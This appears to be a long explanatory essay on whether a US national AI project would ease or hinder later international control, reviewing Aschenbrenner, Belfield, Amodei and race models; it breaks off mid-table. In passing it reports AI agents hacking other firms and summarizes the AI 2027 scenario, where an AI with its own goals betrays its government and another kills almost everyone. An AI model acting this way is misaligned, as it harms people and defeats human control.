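# Whether nationalizing frontier AI makes later internationalization easier or harder

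## What it means to nationalize and to internationalize frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and also the organizations that build them. In the United States, those organizations are private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Nationalizing frontier AI means putting a government in charge of developing it, through ownership, a compulsory merger, or contracts that give the government control. Internationalizing it means moving control over the systems, or over the rules that govern them, from one state to several or to an international body.

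Some people want to nationalize frontier AI first and internationalize it later. The United States would take charge of it, build up a lead (how many months or years its AI is ahead of its nearest rival's), and then offer other countries a share of control on good terms. Others think a government project would turn out military and secret, and that China would race harder in response. People on either side can sincerely want shared control in the end, but they disagree about whether national control brings it closer.

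Proposals to nationalize and to internationalize frontier AI address different risks. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) names misuse (AI that helps someone make a biological weapon), loss of human control over powerful systems, and shifts in the balance of power that set off a military conflict. A government can police misuse inside its own borders and help guard a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained system. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to keep weights from a determined foreign state without government help. But a government can't manage the balance of power alone, because that balance also depends on other countries.

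### Degrees of government control

Hastings-Woodhouse treats government control as a spectrum, with one project under direct government command at the far end. Roughly in order of how much the state takes over, the main forms are:

1. Regulation. Several companies go on building frontier AI and competing, under public rules on testing, security and release. With rules that bind, this is the regulated private path, the main alternative to a national project.
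2. Defense contracts. The state buys the companies' services and gains the influence of a large customer.
3. Equity stakes. The state owns some of the shares. What that buys depends on the rights that come with them. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes proposals for non-voting shares, which would pay citizens part of the profits, and for "golden shares", which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety.
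4. A compulsory consortium. The state makes the companies pool their chips, staff and models in one effort, while the shareholders keep their shares.
5. Full ownership. The state buys the companies, or seizes them.
6. A military program. Officers or defense officials run the work, with cleared staff and a security budget. At wartime speed and expense this becomes a crash program.

Any of the last three could produce a national project, meaning a single government-led program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work.

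The order is only rough, because a government's control over a company doesn't always match its ownership stake. The Defense Production Act lets a president compel companies to accept contracts that national defense requires, and to some extent decide who gets scarce materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a president might use it to reserve most of the country's computing power for a government project. Nobody else could then train a frontier model, even though the state owned no shares. She adds that people dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. A government can also own a tenth of a company without directing anything it does.

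### Ownership, military command and secrecy

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The comparison combines three separate questions: who owns the project, who commands it, and who may know what it is doing.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, pull them apart by setting the bomb program beside the Apollo moon program. Chessen is a former US diplomat and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Both programs, they write, took about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, which would be $100 billion today, so the state was paying on a similar scale each time. But the Manhattan Project was classified, military and devoted to one weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian and drew in schools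 and industry. They want any AGI program to follow Apollo, in part because they expect the Manhattan model to provoke a militarized race with China. (Apollo was itself a race against the Soviet Union, so a civilian agency and good publicity do not take the rivalry out of a program.)

Other combinations already exist. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which Kim presents as a model for AI, is a federally owned company that supplies electricity. The Genesis Mission, a federal AI platform for science that Trump ordered in 2025, belongs to the civilian Energy Department. Yet the order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), applies classification rules to the platform, which legally restrict information to people the government has cleared.

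The claim that nationalization would militarize AI is a prediction about how Washington would run a project. It may well be a good prediction, but it does not follow from the meaning of "nationalization." A foreign government might care a great deal about secrecy and military command and very little about who owns the shares.

### Degrees of internationalization

The international forms differ in what each state gives up:

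1. An incident hotline. Governments warn one another of accidents and attacks, and part with nothing except some information.
2. Common rules with inspection. States accept the same limits, for instance on how large a system anyone may train, and let others check. The checking is what negotiators call verification.
3. An allied consortium. Friendly states pool money, chips and researchers, share the systems that result, and keep everyone else out.
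4. A non-proliferation bargain. States forgo the dangerous technology, and those that have it offer its peaceful benefits and promises of security in return. The Non-Proliferation Treaty for nuclear weapons is the pattern.
5. A pooled project. Rivals as well as friends build the most advanced system together, and none of them keeps a better one at home.
6. A global authority. An international body owns or licenses the dangerous work itself, as the United States proposed for atomic energy after the Second World War in the Baruch Plan.

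Like the other list, this one does not run in a single order from less to more international. An allied consortium shares a great deal with a few countries, while a non-proliferation bargain shares fairly little with almost all countries and leaves the technology with the states that already had it.

In practice, states are near the top of the list, where they give up least. Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to open an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed that a human should take part in any major military decision that uses AI. The same week, Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that might restrain AI and would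 not allow it (Interfax-Ukraine, *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*).

### Sharing with allies and sharing with a rival

"Other countries" includes both allies and rivals, and the same act can reassure one and alarm the other because they have different worries. An ally worries about building its economy on American models and then losing access to them, while a rival worries about being dominated.

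American export policy in November 2026 did roughly this. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft* described a plan to designate more than two dozen companies as AI "national champions", with faster export licences and access to federal financing, so that foreign governments would buy American packages of chips and models instead of Chinese ones. According to CNA's *Trump administration to name Nvidia, other AI firms as US 'national champions'*, the story came from the Wall Street Journal and Reuters could not immediately confirm it. On 16 November the Commerce Department, which runs the program, tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Together, these measures would make American AI easier to buy in Latin America, for example, and harder to get in China.

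Whether a national project counts as internationalized can depend on which country is judging. If Washington gave Britain and Japan board seats and a share of the computing power, they would see the project as internationalized, while Beijing would see a larger opposing bloc. A direct deal between Washington and Beijing could instead include China but leave US allies under limits they had no part in writing. Any claim that a national project helps or hinders internationalization therefore has to specify which countries would be included.

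### What "easier" and "harder" mean

"Easier" and "harder" here refer to both the chance that states reach a later agreement and how good it is if they do. Its quality depends on which states join, what it limits, whether the parties can check on one another, and whether it arrives before the systems it is meant to govern.

Nationalizing frontier AI can make an international agreement less likely but more valuable. As an illustration with invented numbers, score an agreement's value from 0 (a press release) to 1 (inspected limits that every major builder of AI accepts). Suppose that without a national project there is a 40 percent chance of an agreement worth 0.3, for an expected value of 0.12. With a national project, suppose the chance falls to 20 percent because the rival is angry, but the agreement is worth 0.7 because only two governments need to be bound and each has full command of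 its own program. The expected value is then 0.14, which is slightly higher. A different guess about any of the four numbers could reverse the result, and much of the dispute is over such guesses. The calculation also leaves out what happens if there is no agreement, in which case two opposing state programs may be more dangerous than several competing companies.

The fair comparison for a national project is regulated private development, since almost any public control looks good next to an unregulated free-for-all. Regulation already gives a government some control over the companies, and so something to offer in a negotiation.

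Fair historical tests are also hard to find. Governments tend to take over a technology when a war or a rival's breakthrough has already frightened them. If talks on internationalizing it then fail, that fear may be the cause, and the takeover may have made little difference.

### How far US control had gone by December 2026

American companies still own and run American frontier AI, and the federal checks on how they build and release it are mostly voluntary. In May 2026 several developers agreed to give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to new models before release, according to the consultancy EY. An executive order in June gave agencies including the Treasury and the National Security Agency until 1 August to draw up a voluntary framework under which companies would disclose their models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling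 Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that some people wanted to make the testing mandatory but lost. The final window for tests before release was 30 days, and the order expressly rules out reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Defense contracts have gone further. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security reports that in May the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. These agreements bring military use and secrecy without public ownership. But the department is a customer, and nothing in the announcement gives it control over what the companies build next.

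The best-known document of the year is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI in general. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds humans.) Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI, at a time when, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes, AI agents from several companies had recently hacked into other firms. Each company promised:

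- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
- an internal team to make sure that those controls work;
- an outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that someone fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties or means of enforcement and does not specify who picks the auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories did not agree on a common testing method or a government-appointed auditor. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The text does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’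 accord*. Until Congress does something like that, the United States lacks even the regulated private path, and the argument over nationalization compares two arrangements that do not yet exist.

On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a Super Intelligence Force. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump described its job as coordinating federal efforts to keep America in the lead and consulting companies, consumers and religious groups. A month later the Justice Department added a task force against foreign manipulation and fraud in AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

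Public ownership is more actively debated. The government took a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. In June 2026 Trump said it might also take stakes in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company give the government a 5 percent stake, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). In late November Trump said it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in Nvidia as well, though Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) reported no decision and no earlier talks.

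Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) calls all this nationalization. A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, but it would bring very little control. Unless the shares came with something like a veto, the companies would still decide what to train and when. Trump has presented the stakes as a way for the public to share in the profits, and a foreign government could learn almost nothing from a dividend about whether it faces a state weapons program.

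Some also advocate outright seizure. In October, Ackerman (2026) argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that a technology he likens to a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay with a few very rich owners. When readers took this for a bailout, he replied on 2 November in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse describes narrower powers under the Act, to compel contracts and steer supplies. Taking the companies without payment would presumably require Congress and a long fight in the courts.

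## The case for a national project first

The best-known argument for a national project comes from *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028, and he thinks it should have one.

He doesn't insist on public ownership. He expects the leading labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture with the big cloud-computing companies and the government. The government might deal with this venture much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the dangerous early period had passed, the companies could go back to building civilian products, as Boeing did when it used its work on military bombers to develop the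 707 airliner. His argument starts with the threat of espionage and ends with an offer to China, and the later steps depend on the earlier ones.

### Theft

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished system without paying for the chips or the research. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another essay in the series, Aschenbrenner writes that he worries most about China stealing an automated AI researcher just before an "intelligence explosion", when AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply. China could then start its own intelligence explosion, and any American lead would vanish.

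He cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its top priority, and that only something like a government project could reduce the chance to below 10 percent. A state can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison, guard data centers like military bases and call on the National Security Agency. Researchers would work in the sealed rooms that governments use for classified material, on computers with no outside connection.

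One anonymous estimate is weak evidence for a step this important. The RAND finding on government help that Hastings-Woodhouse cites also supports it, but help could also mean the NSA testing a private company's defenses. Spies steal from governments too, and Aschenbrenner's own list of their thefts includes 22 million security-clearance files taken from the US government. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) argues that protecting weights from foreign adversaries would take an unprecedented level of security. If so, a national project could not rely on copying an existing security system.

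RAND has extended its work to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, and considers them far harder to guard than model weights because they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Aschenbrenner thinks these insights could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He argues that perhaps only dozens of people need to know the key details of any one breakthrough, so a project could vet and monitor those people closely.

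Aschenbrenner's historical example is from 1940, when the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to withhold his measurements on graphite. German scientists made an error in their own graphite measurement, had nothing to check it against, and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner believes doomed their bomb effort. The example illustrates the value of secrecy, but Fermi kept this secret at the urging of a fellow physicist, Leo Szilard, more than a year before the full-scale American bomb program began in December 1941.

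### What a longer lead buys

Suppose the United States and a rival country are building the same system, making it safe takes six months of extra work, and the rival will skip that work. If the United States has a three-month lead and does all the safety work, it finishes three months behind. If it refuses to come second, it can do at most three months of the work. With a twelve-month lead, it can do all six months and still finish six months ahead.

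A longer lead also changes the rival's incentives. If the leader pauses for safety, a rival three months behind can win by cutting corners. A rival twelve months behind can cut every corner and still lose, so it may as well be careful if all it cares about is coming first.

Someone who cares mostly about safety might want one country to be far ahead, because a country with a twelve-month lead can wait without an agreement with its rival. If the lead is only three months, the country can safely wait only if it trusts its rival to wait too, which requires an agreement and some way to check it. Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail* compares a two-year lead with a two-month one, and says the leader could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by delaying six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

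Today, though, no one can use that lead. Say that one American company is twelve months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American company. If it stops for six months, its American rival overtakes it, so its usable lead is one month. Merging the labs would let a single decision-maker use the full twelve months. Research on races gives this some support. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more competitors moves its resources toward speed. However, a law that made every American lab pause at the same time would also make the full twelve months usable. Aschenbrenner rejects regulation because he thinks it would be too slow in a year when the situation changes every week, but by his own account regulation may be appropriate if AI progress turns out slower.

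Security would slow the merged project. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* describes researchers waiting for approval to run experiments or use tools, and unable to run some experiments at all. Aschenbrenner accepts a slowdown of around 10 percent because he would rather keep 90 percent of American progress than have all of it stolen. Suppose the United States needs 24 months to finish and the rival needs 36. At 90 percent speed, the American project takes almost 27 months and its lead shrinks from twelve months to about nine, which is still enough for the safety work. At 75 percent speed, it takes 32 months and the lead shrinks to four, so the project again has to choose between safety and winning.

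Factors other than the lead also matter in a formal race model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016 and that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if the other team wins safely, where *e* is "enmity", or how much it hates to lose.

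When both teams can see each other's capability, the leader picks the highest safety level, *s*, at which the runner-up won't try to overtake. If the lead is Δ, the runner-up can win only by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most about *s* − Δ to it, while losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up stays in second place as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/*e*, or zero once the lead is as large as the enmity.

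With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the risk in the model is 50 percent. Doubling the lead removes the risk entirely, as advocates of a national project would hope. But if the project raises the lead to 0.4 and also raises enmity to 0.8, the risk is still 50 percent. Enmity between real countries has no such score, but the model illustrates why a government has to consider how much hostility a project would create as well as how many months of lead it would add.

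The result also assumes that both teams know the size of the lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. A project in sealed facilities hides its capabilities by design, so it would need a way to show its rival that it was ahead.

### Who gives the orders

Aschenbrenner doesn't want a chief executive to hold what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in the world. He thinks a private owner of superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the government, and he trusts courts, elections, and generals who refuse illegal orders more than a company's charter. He notes that special governance structures at AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested", presumably a reference to the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman in 2023 and then had to take him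 back.

He also expects decisions that no company should make alone. In his example, a project's safety measurements are ambiguous, delaying the next training run by three months might resolve them, and intelligence reports have just come in that China stole the weights and is racing ahead. He says he isn't confident that a government would handle this well, but he thinks the startups would do worse.

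Advocates of nationalizing first can extend this argument to diplomacy, although Aschenbrenner mostly argues from domestic control. A foreign government can sign an agreement with Washington more easily than with six companies. Washington can also credibly promise a pause in training only if it can order one, which it can't do under the voluntary accord of September 2026. But the same authority would let a later president order training to resume, so government control helps more with carrying out promises than with making them last.

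### Why the offer comes after the lead

Aschenbrenner calls an early AI treaty "fanciful" because of the risk of breakout, in which one party secretly restarts its program and gains a decisive advantage before the others can respond. He contrasts such a treaty with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so one that cheated by building some more would have gained little. A world with no warheads would be much less stable, because a country that secretly built a few could threaten everyone. He thinks an AI treaty would have the same weakness if a few months' lead in AI is decisive.

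So he would have the United States wait until it is clearly going to win, then offer China peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for restraint. China would know it couldn't win and would have little choice but to negotiate. Other governments would face a similar choice, since the United States could share the technology only with those that accepted its terms.

### Is a national project coming anyway?

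Aschenbrenner's main claim, which he calls descriptive, is that a government project will happen whether or not anyone likes it. He compares the process to the early months of Covid, when officials dismissed the danger and then, within weeks, Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. If he is right, the open questions are when the government steps in, how competent it is, and which countries it brings with it. He prefers an early start because security would take a couple of years to build, and if the government waited until the last minute, the secrets would already have been stolen.

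Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, with officials asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. He expected the project to be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028, an intelligence explosion to follow in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to exist by 2030.

As of December 2026, the period he forecast has only just begun, so the forecast hasn't failed. Some of the talk came early. A congressional commission had recommended a Manhattan-style program by November 2024, and in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned during a contract dispute with Anthropic that he could invoke the Defense Production Act. But the labs haven't merged, and the companies still decide what to train.

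The mechanism he described has also been partly tested. He thought that frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own, would push the government into taking over. In 2026 AI agents from several companies did hack into other firms, and the administration responded with the voluntary accord. Perhaps the demonstrations weren't frightening enough, or perhaps a government under pressure tries milder measures first and finds them sufficient.

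*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* argues that Aschenbrenner's positions are inconsistent, because someone who expects the standard techniques for aligning AI to work has no reason to demand wartime custody of it. This seems unfair. He wants custody largely because of the rivalry with China and the risk of theft, and a model would still be worth stealing if it were aligned.

### "Negotiation from strength"

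The idea of getting ahead and then making an offer is much older than AI. It became American policy in 1950, the year after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and the Communists won the civil war in China. That February, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that negotiation alone couldn't bring peace, because the Second World War had left "situations of weakness" that invited Soviet interference. The remedy was to create "situations of strength". According to the Otago Daily Times' *Counter to Possible Soviet Aggression* (1950), he added that Washington wasn't considering a fresh approach to Moscow on international control of atomic energy, though it kept its position under review. Sharing control of atomic energy would have to wait until the West was stronger.

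Time reported that Acheson also thought agreements with Moscow were useful when they registered "facts or a situation which exists". By January 1951 this view was settled enough that Philip Jessup, an ambassador at large, wrote in a top-secret memorandum, *Negotiations with the Soviets*, that the United States had argued for "positions of strength as a background for negotiations". Anthony Eden, the British statesman, later told the House of Commons that "negotiation from strength" might relax the tension, and President Eisenhower hoped that growing Western power would make Moscow less stubborn, as Time's *The Cold War* recorded.

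In her 1962 book *Negotiation from Strength*, Coral Bell, an Australian scholar of international relations, examined how this policy had worked out. Kirkus Reviews quotes her conclusion that by 1960 it had left the West in a negotiating position "much inferior" to the one it had in 1950. Michael Wesley summarizes her explanation in *Power and International Relations* (2014), edited by Ball and Lee. Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, couldn't hold talks when the West's comparative strength made them most advantageous, because public opinion at home was too inflamed. In the same volume, Ian Hall describes how demands for talks from Winston Churchill, the Soviets and the public overtook Dulles while he was still building up Western strength. The talks that followed failed to produce a deal.

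The people who adopted the policy may have been sincere. While they were building strength, it seemed too early to negotiate, and once the build-up had worked, the voters who had supported it out of fear of Moscow weren't in a mood for concessions. An American president who had spent several years and an enormous budget on beating China to superintelligence might find it similarly hard to announce that he would now share it. But the analogy is imperfect, because the Soviet Union kept building weapons throughout the 1950s, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the leader in AI to pull away, which would improve its bargaining position over time.

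### What the argument needs

The lead has to outlast the safety work. In the example with a twelve-month lead, the United States spends six months making its system safe. That leaves six months to convince China that it has lost, agree on terms, and arrange a way to verify them. Six months is a short time to negotiate a treaty, and leads in AI may not last a year.

The leading country also has to want to share. Aschenbrenner thinks early treaties would fail because a few months' lead is decisive, but a country with a decisive lead doesn't need a treaty. He would have it offer to share anyway, mainly to avoid a standoff or a last-ditch attack on the Western project. That is a good reason while China can still do damage, but it weakens as the lead grows. Once China can no longer do damage, the offer depends on the goodwill of whoever is in charge, or on a commitment they made earlier and can't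 easily undo.

The rival also has to prefer the deal to resistance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials who can't accept lagging behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that when people chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, falling behind pushed them toward the riskier kind. Participants in an experiment aren't governments, but if Chinese leaders react the same way, the lead that lets Washington slow down would push Beijing to take more risks.

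Bell thought that in international affairs "the prospect of loss is a stronger motive" than the hope of gain, and that a nation might risk its survival to resist a dangerous enemy's advance into its sphere of power. Aschenbrenner recognizes this danger, writing that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous" in the period before one side pulls irreversibly ahead, since the other could still try to disable its computing clusters. To prevent such a strike, Washington would have to make its offer while China could still attack, which may be well before anyone is sure who has won.

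## What the crash-program proposals offer other countries

Most of the 2024 and 2025 proposals for an American crash program devote much space to the race and little to what other countries would gain. Aschenbrenner gives his international terms in two bullet points near the end of his chapter on the project in *Situational Awareness*. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a Manhattan-style program the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spent a few sentences on the subject in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay mostly about the good that AI could do. He wants an "entente", a coalition of democracies that stays ahead in AI and takes advantage of its lead. He doesn't propose a government project, and private companies could do all the building.

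*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the fullest terms for other countries. It proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, alongside an international inspection agency.

Two other works describe a national project without recommending it. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) analyze what they call the US National Project and argue against it. They belong to the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to escape human control. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a race between the United States and China until they reach a deal.

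### Which allies get in

Aschenbrenner would admit Britain because Google DeepMind is there, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and NATO countries and other democracies for their industry. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Each promised not to use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.

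Taken literally, the promise about consent would be an enormous concession. Tokyo or London could veto an American use of superintelligence. But Aschenbrenner writes only that the pact "might look like" Quebec. He does count "helpful checks and balances" among the advantages of having allies, without spelling out what they could block. He also wants the trillion-dollar computing clusters built in the United States, so an ally's veto would work only as long as Washington chose to respect it. (The wartime partners had no such luck. As Belfield notes, the United States denied Britain and Canada access to the bomb after the war.)

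Belfield's list of members is similar but adds Taiwan, Canada and Australia by name, and he is more candid about who would be in charge. He considers requiring unanimity, giving each state one vote, and weighting votes by how much each state pays, as the International Monetary Fund does. He expects Washington to dislike all of these because they could produce deadlock or leave it outvoted. He thinks the US government would more likely make the decisions and consult the other members, or simply inform them, though they could complain or leave.

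He compares this to the F-35 fighter program, which allies joined at one of three tiers. The tiers differed in how much a country paid, how much technology it received, and where it stood in the queue for aircraft. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for running late and over budget.

In return for money, chips, researchers and electricity, the allies would get to use the models. They might all connect to one American facility, or the partnership could send the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt them for local use. Belfield compares the second method to a central enrichment plant that ships reactor fuel to power stations abroad while inspectors check that nobody diverts it. An ally that held the weights could keep using them after a quarrel with Washington, though the license would limit what it could do with them and the model would quickly become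 outdated.

He also ranks this partnership, a purely national project and private companies on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. The national project comes last on avoiding a race, keeping the peace and preventing misuse. These rankings are one researcher's judgments, which he offers as a contribution to an unsettled debate, but they make the case for including allies from the start in terms that supporters of a national project could debate.

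The program the USCC recommends has no foreign members. The recommendation mentions no allies or treaty and sets no date or condition for sharing anything. The USCC asks Congress to fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI and to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asks the Pentagon to give AI equipment a "DX rating", its highest priority for scarce supplies.

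The report's other key recommendations treat allies as partners in denying technology to China. The commission wanted a senior official to win more foreign support for American export controls. On these terms, Japan or the Netherlands would give up sales to China to help protect the AGI, but would get no stake in it. The recommendation to Congress is short, so it may omit a later stage without ruling it out. Still, all 12 commissioners voted to approve the report, and Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), which drew on an interview with two of them, described the purpose as being the first to achieve AGI.

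### What everyone else is offered

Aschenbrenner models his offer to countries outside the inner pact, including non-democracies, on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that shared civilian nuclear technology. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against countries that signed up. In return, those countries would refrain from building superintelligence themselves, make safety commitments about how they deploy AI, and accept limits on uses with military potential. He also wants the United States to enforce non-proliferation "if necessary", so a country that refused the offer could still face enforcement.

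Amodei also invokes Atoms for Peace, but he would ask countries for something different in return. In the passage that *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes, the coalition would use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer the benefits of AI as the carrot. More and more countries would get those benefits in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy, until its worst adversaries were isolated. The article, which treats the plan as a way to change China's political system, also describes the coalition using its AI to defeat censorship in autocracies.

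Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference would let the Chinese Communist Party stay in power if it gave up the race. Under Amodei's terms, as that article reads them, the party would give up the race and then face a campaign against the censorship it relies on. Beijing may therefore find Amodei's terms harder to accept, even though his coalition sounds gentler because no government has to seize or merge companies.

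In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark reports that the think tank RAND also calls the strategy an "entente", while others privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". He argues that the strategy is flawed and works against American security. The private names are a reasonable guide to how the offer would sound in Beijing.

Belfield proposes keeping the rules separate from the project to develop AI. An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would write safety standards, monitor whether governments and companies followed them, and help countries get access to the technology. A companion agreement would let a country import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. So a country such as Brazil would have to regulate its own AI companies and let the agency check on them. It could then import the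 chips and would get help with skills and infrastructure, but it wouldn't get a vote in the partnership.

He concedes that this would divide the world into states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not, as critics say the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. He expects big chip buyers like Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent it. He suggests that poorer countries that don't buy many chips might bargain with the data their people have contributed to training, or with the harm that misuse on their territory could do abroad, but leaves the question open.

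All of these offers depend on the promised benefits arriving. Barnett and Scher doubt that a government could make such a promise binding, since hard commitments to share benefits are probably technically infeasible for now. They suggest softer ones, such as reserving some computing power or a quantity of model use for other countries, or working with them on research. Whoever runs the data center can withdraw any of these. Atoms for Peace could at least leave a recipient with a reactor on its soil, whereas a country that uses an American model over the internet has nothing left once Washington cuts it off.

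### What the rival is offered

No proposal lets China into the project itself. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would make China an offer once it had little hope of winning. Belfield calls a joint US-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of theft. In his sequence, the allies agree on a pilot, train a model, scale up, and then bring in the remaining private and national projects by directing the best chips to the partnership. "Agreements with adversaries" are the fifth and last step.

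At that point, he offers China information. A partnership has to give its members risk assessments and tell them when a training run will start, how long it will last and how much computing it will use. It could share some of this with a rival after removing the sensitive parts, and might eventually accept inspections. He thinks allied involvement would itself be reassuring, because a president would find it hard to secretly persuade a dozen governments and companies to join a surprise attack. Beijing could answer that under his rules Washington makes the decisions and might not consult anyone in an emergency.

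The order is also awkward. China would be most suspicious while the partnership was growing and absorbing its competitors, before any formal agreements. Belfield's inspection agency wouldn't have to wait for the partnership, because it would grow out of the existing government institutes that test AI models and the international AI summits, which China has attended. It is the only arrangement in these proposals that could let China take part before the United States had won.

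*AI 2027* shows how a late offer might go. In its more hopeful ending, the US government gives the leading company much of the trailing companies' computing power, slows down to make its AI safe, and reaches a deal with China in 2028. The two countries' AI systems do much of the real bargaining, and China's system, which has its own goals, betrays its government. By 2030 the Communist Party has fallen, and the world has a federal government that uses the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control.

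In the other ending, the Americans never slow down. The two powers still make a deal to replace their systems with a jointly designed one, but neither side controls its AI any longer, and the new system eventually kills almost everyone.

The scenario is meant as a forecast, not a recommendation. Because it is fiction, it can't be evidence that such a deal would work or fail. But it draws attention to an assumption in Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's plans, that the governments negotiating understand and control what they are trading away. It also shows how an agreement can count as a success for its sponsors while the other party loses everything it was trying to protect.

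### The terms side by side

| Proposal | Who is inside | What outsiders get | What they give up | When sharing starts | What could force the leader to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness, inner pact | The US, Britain, Japan, South Korea, NATO and other democracies | Allies get a joint project and perhaps a say over its use | Allies pool their talent, chips and industry | During development | Allies' chips and researchers |
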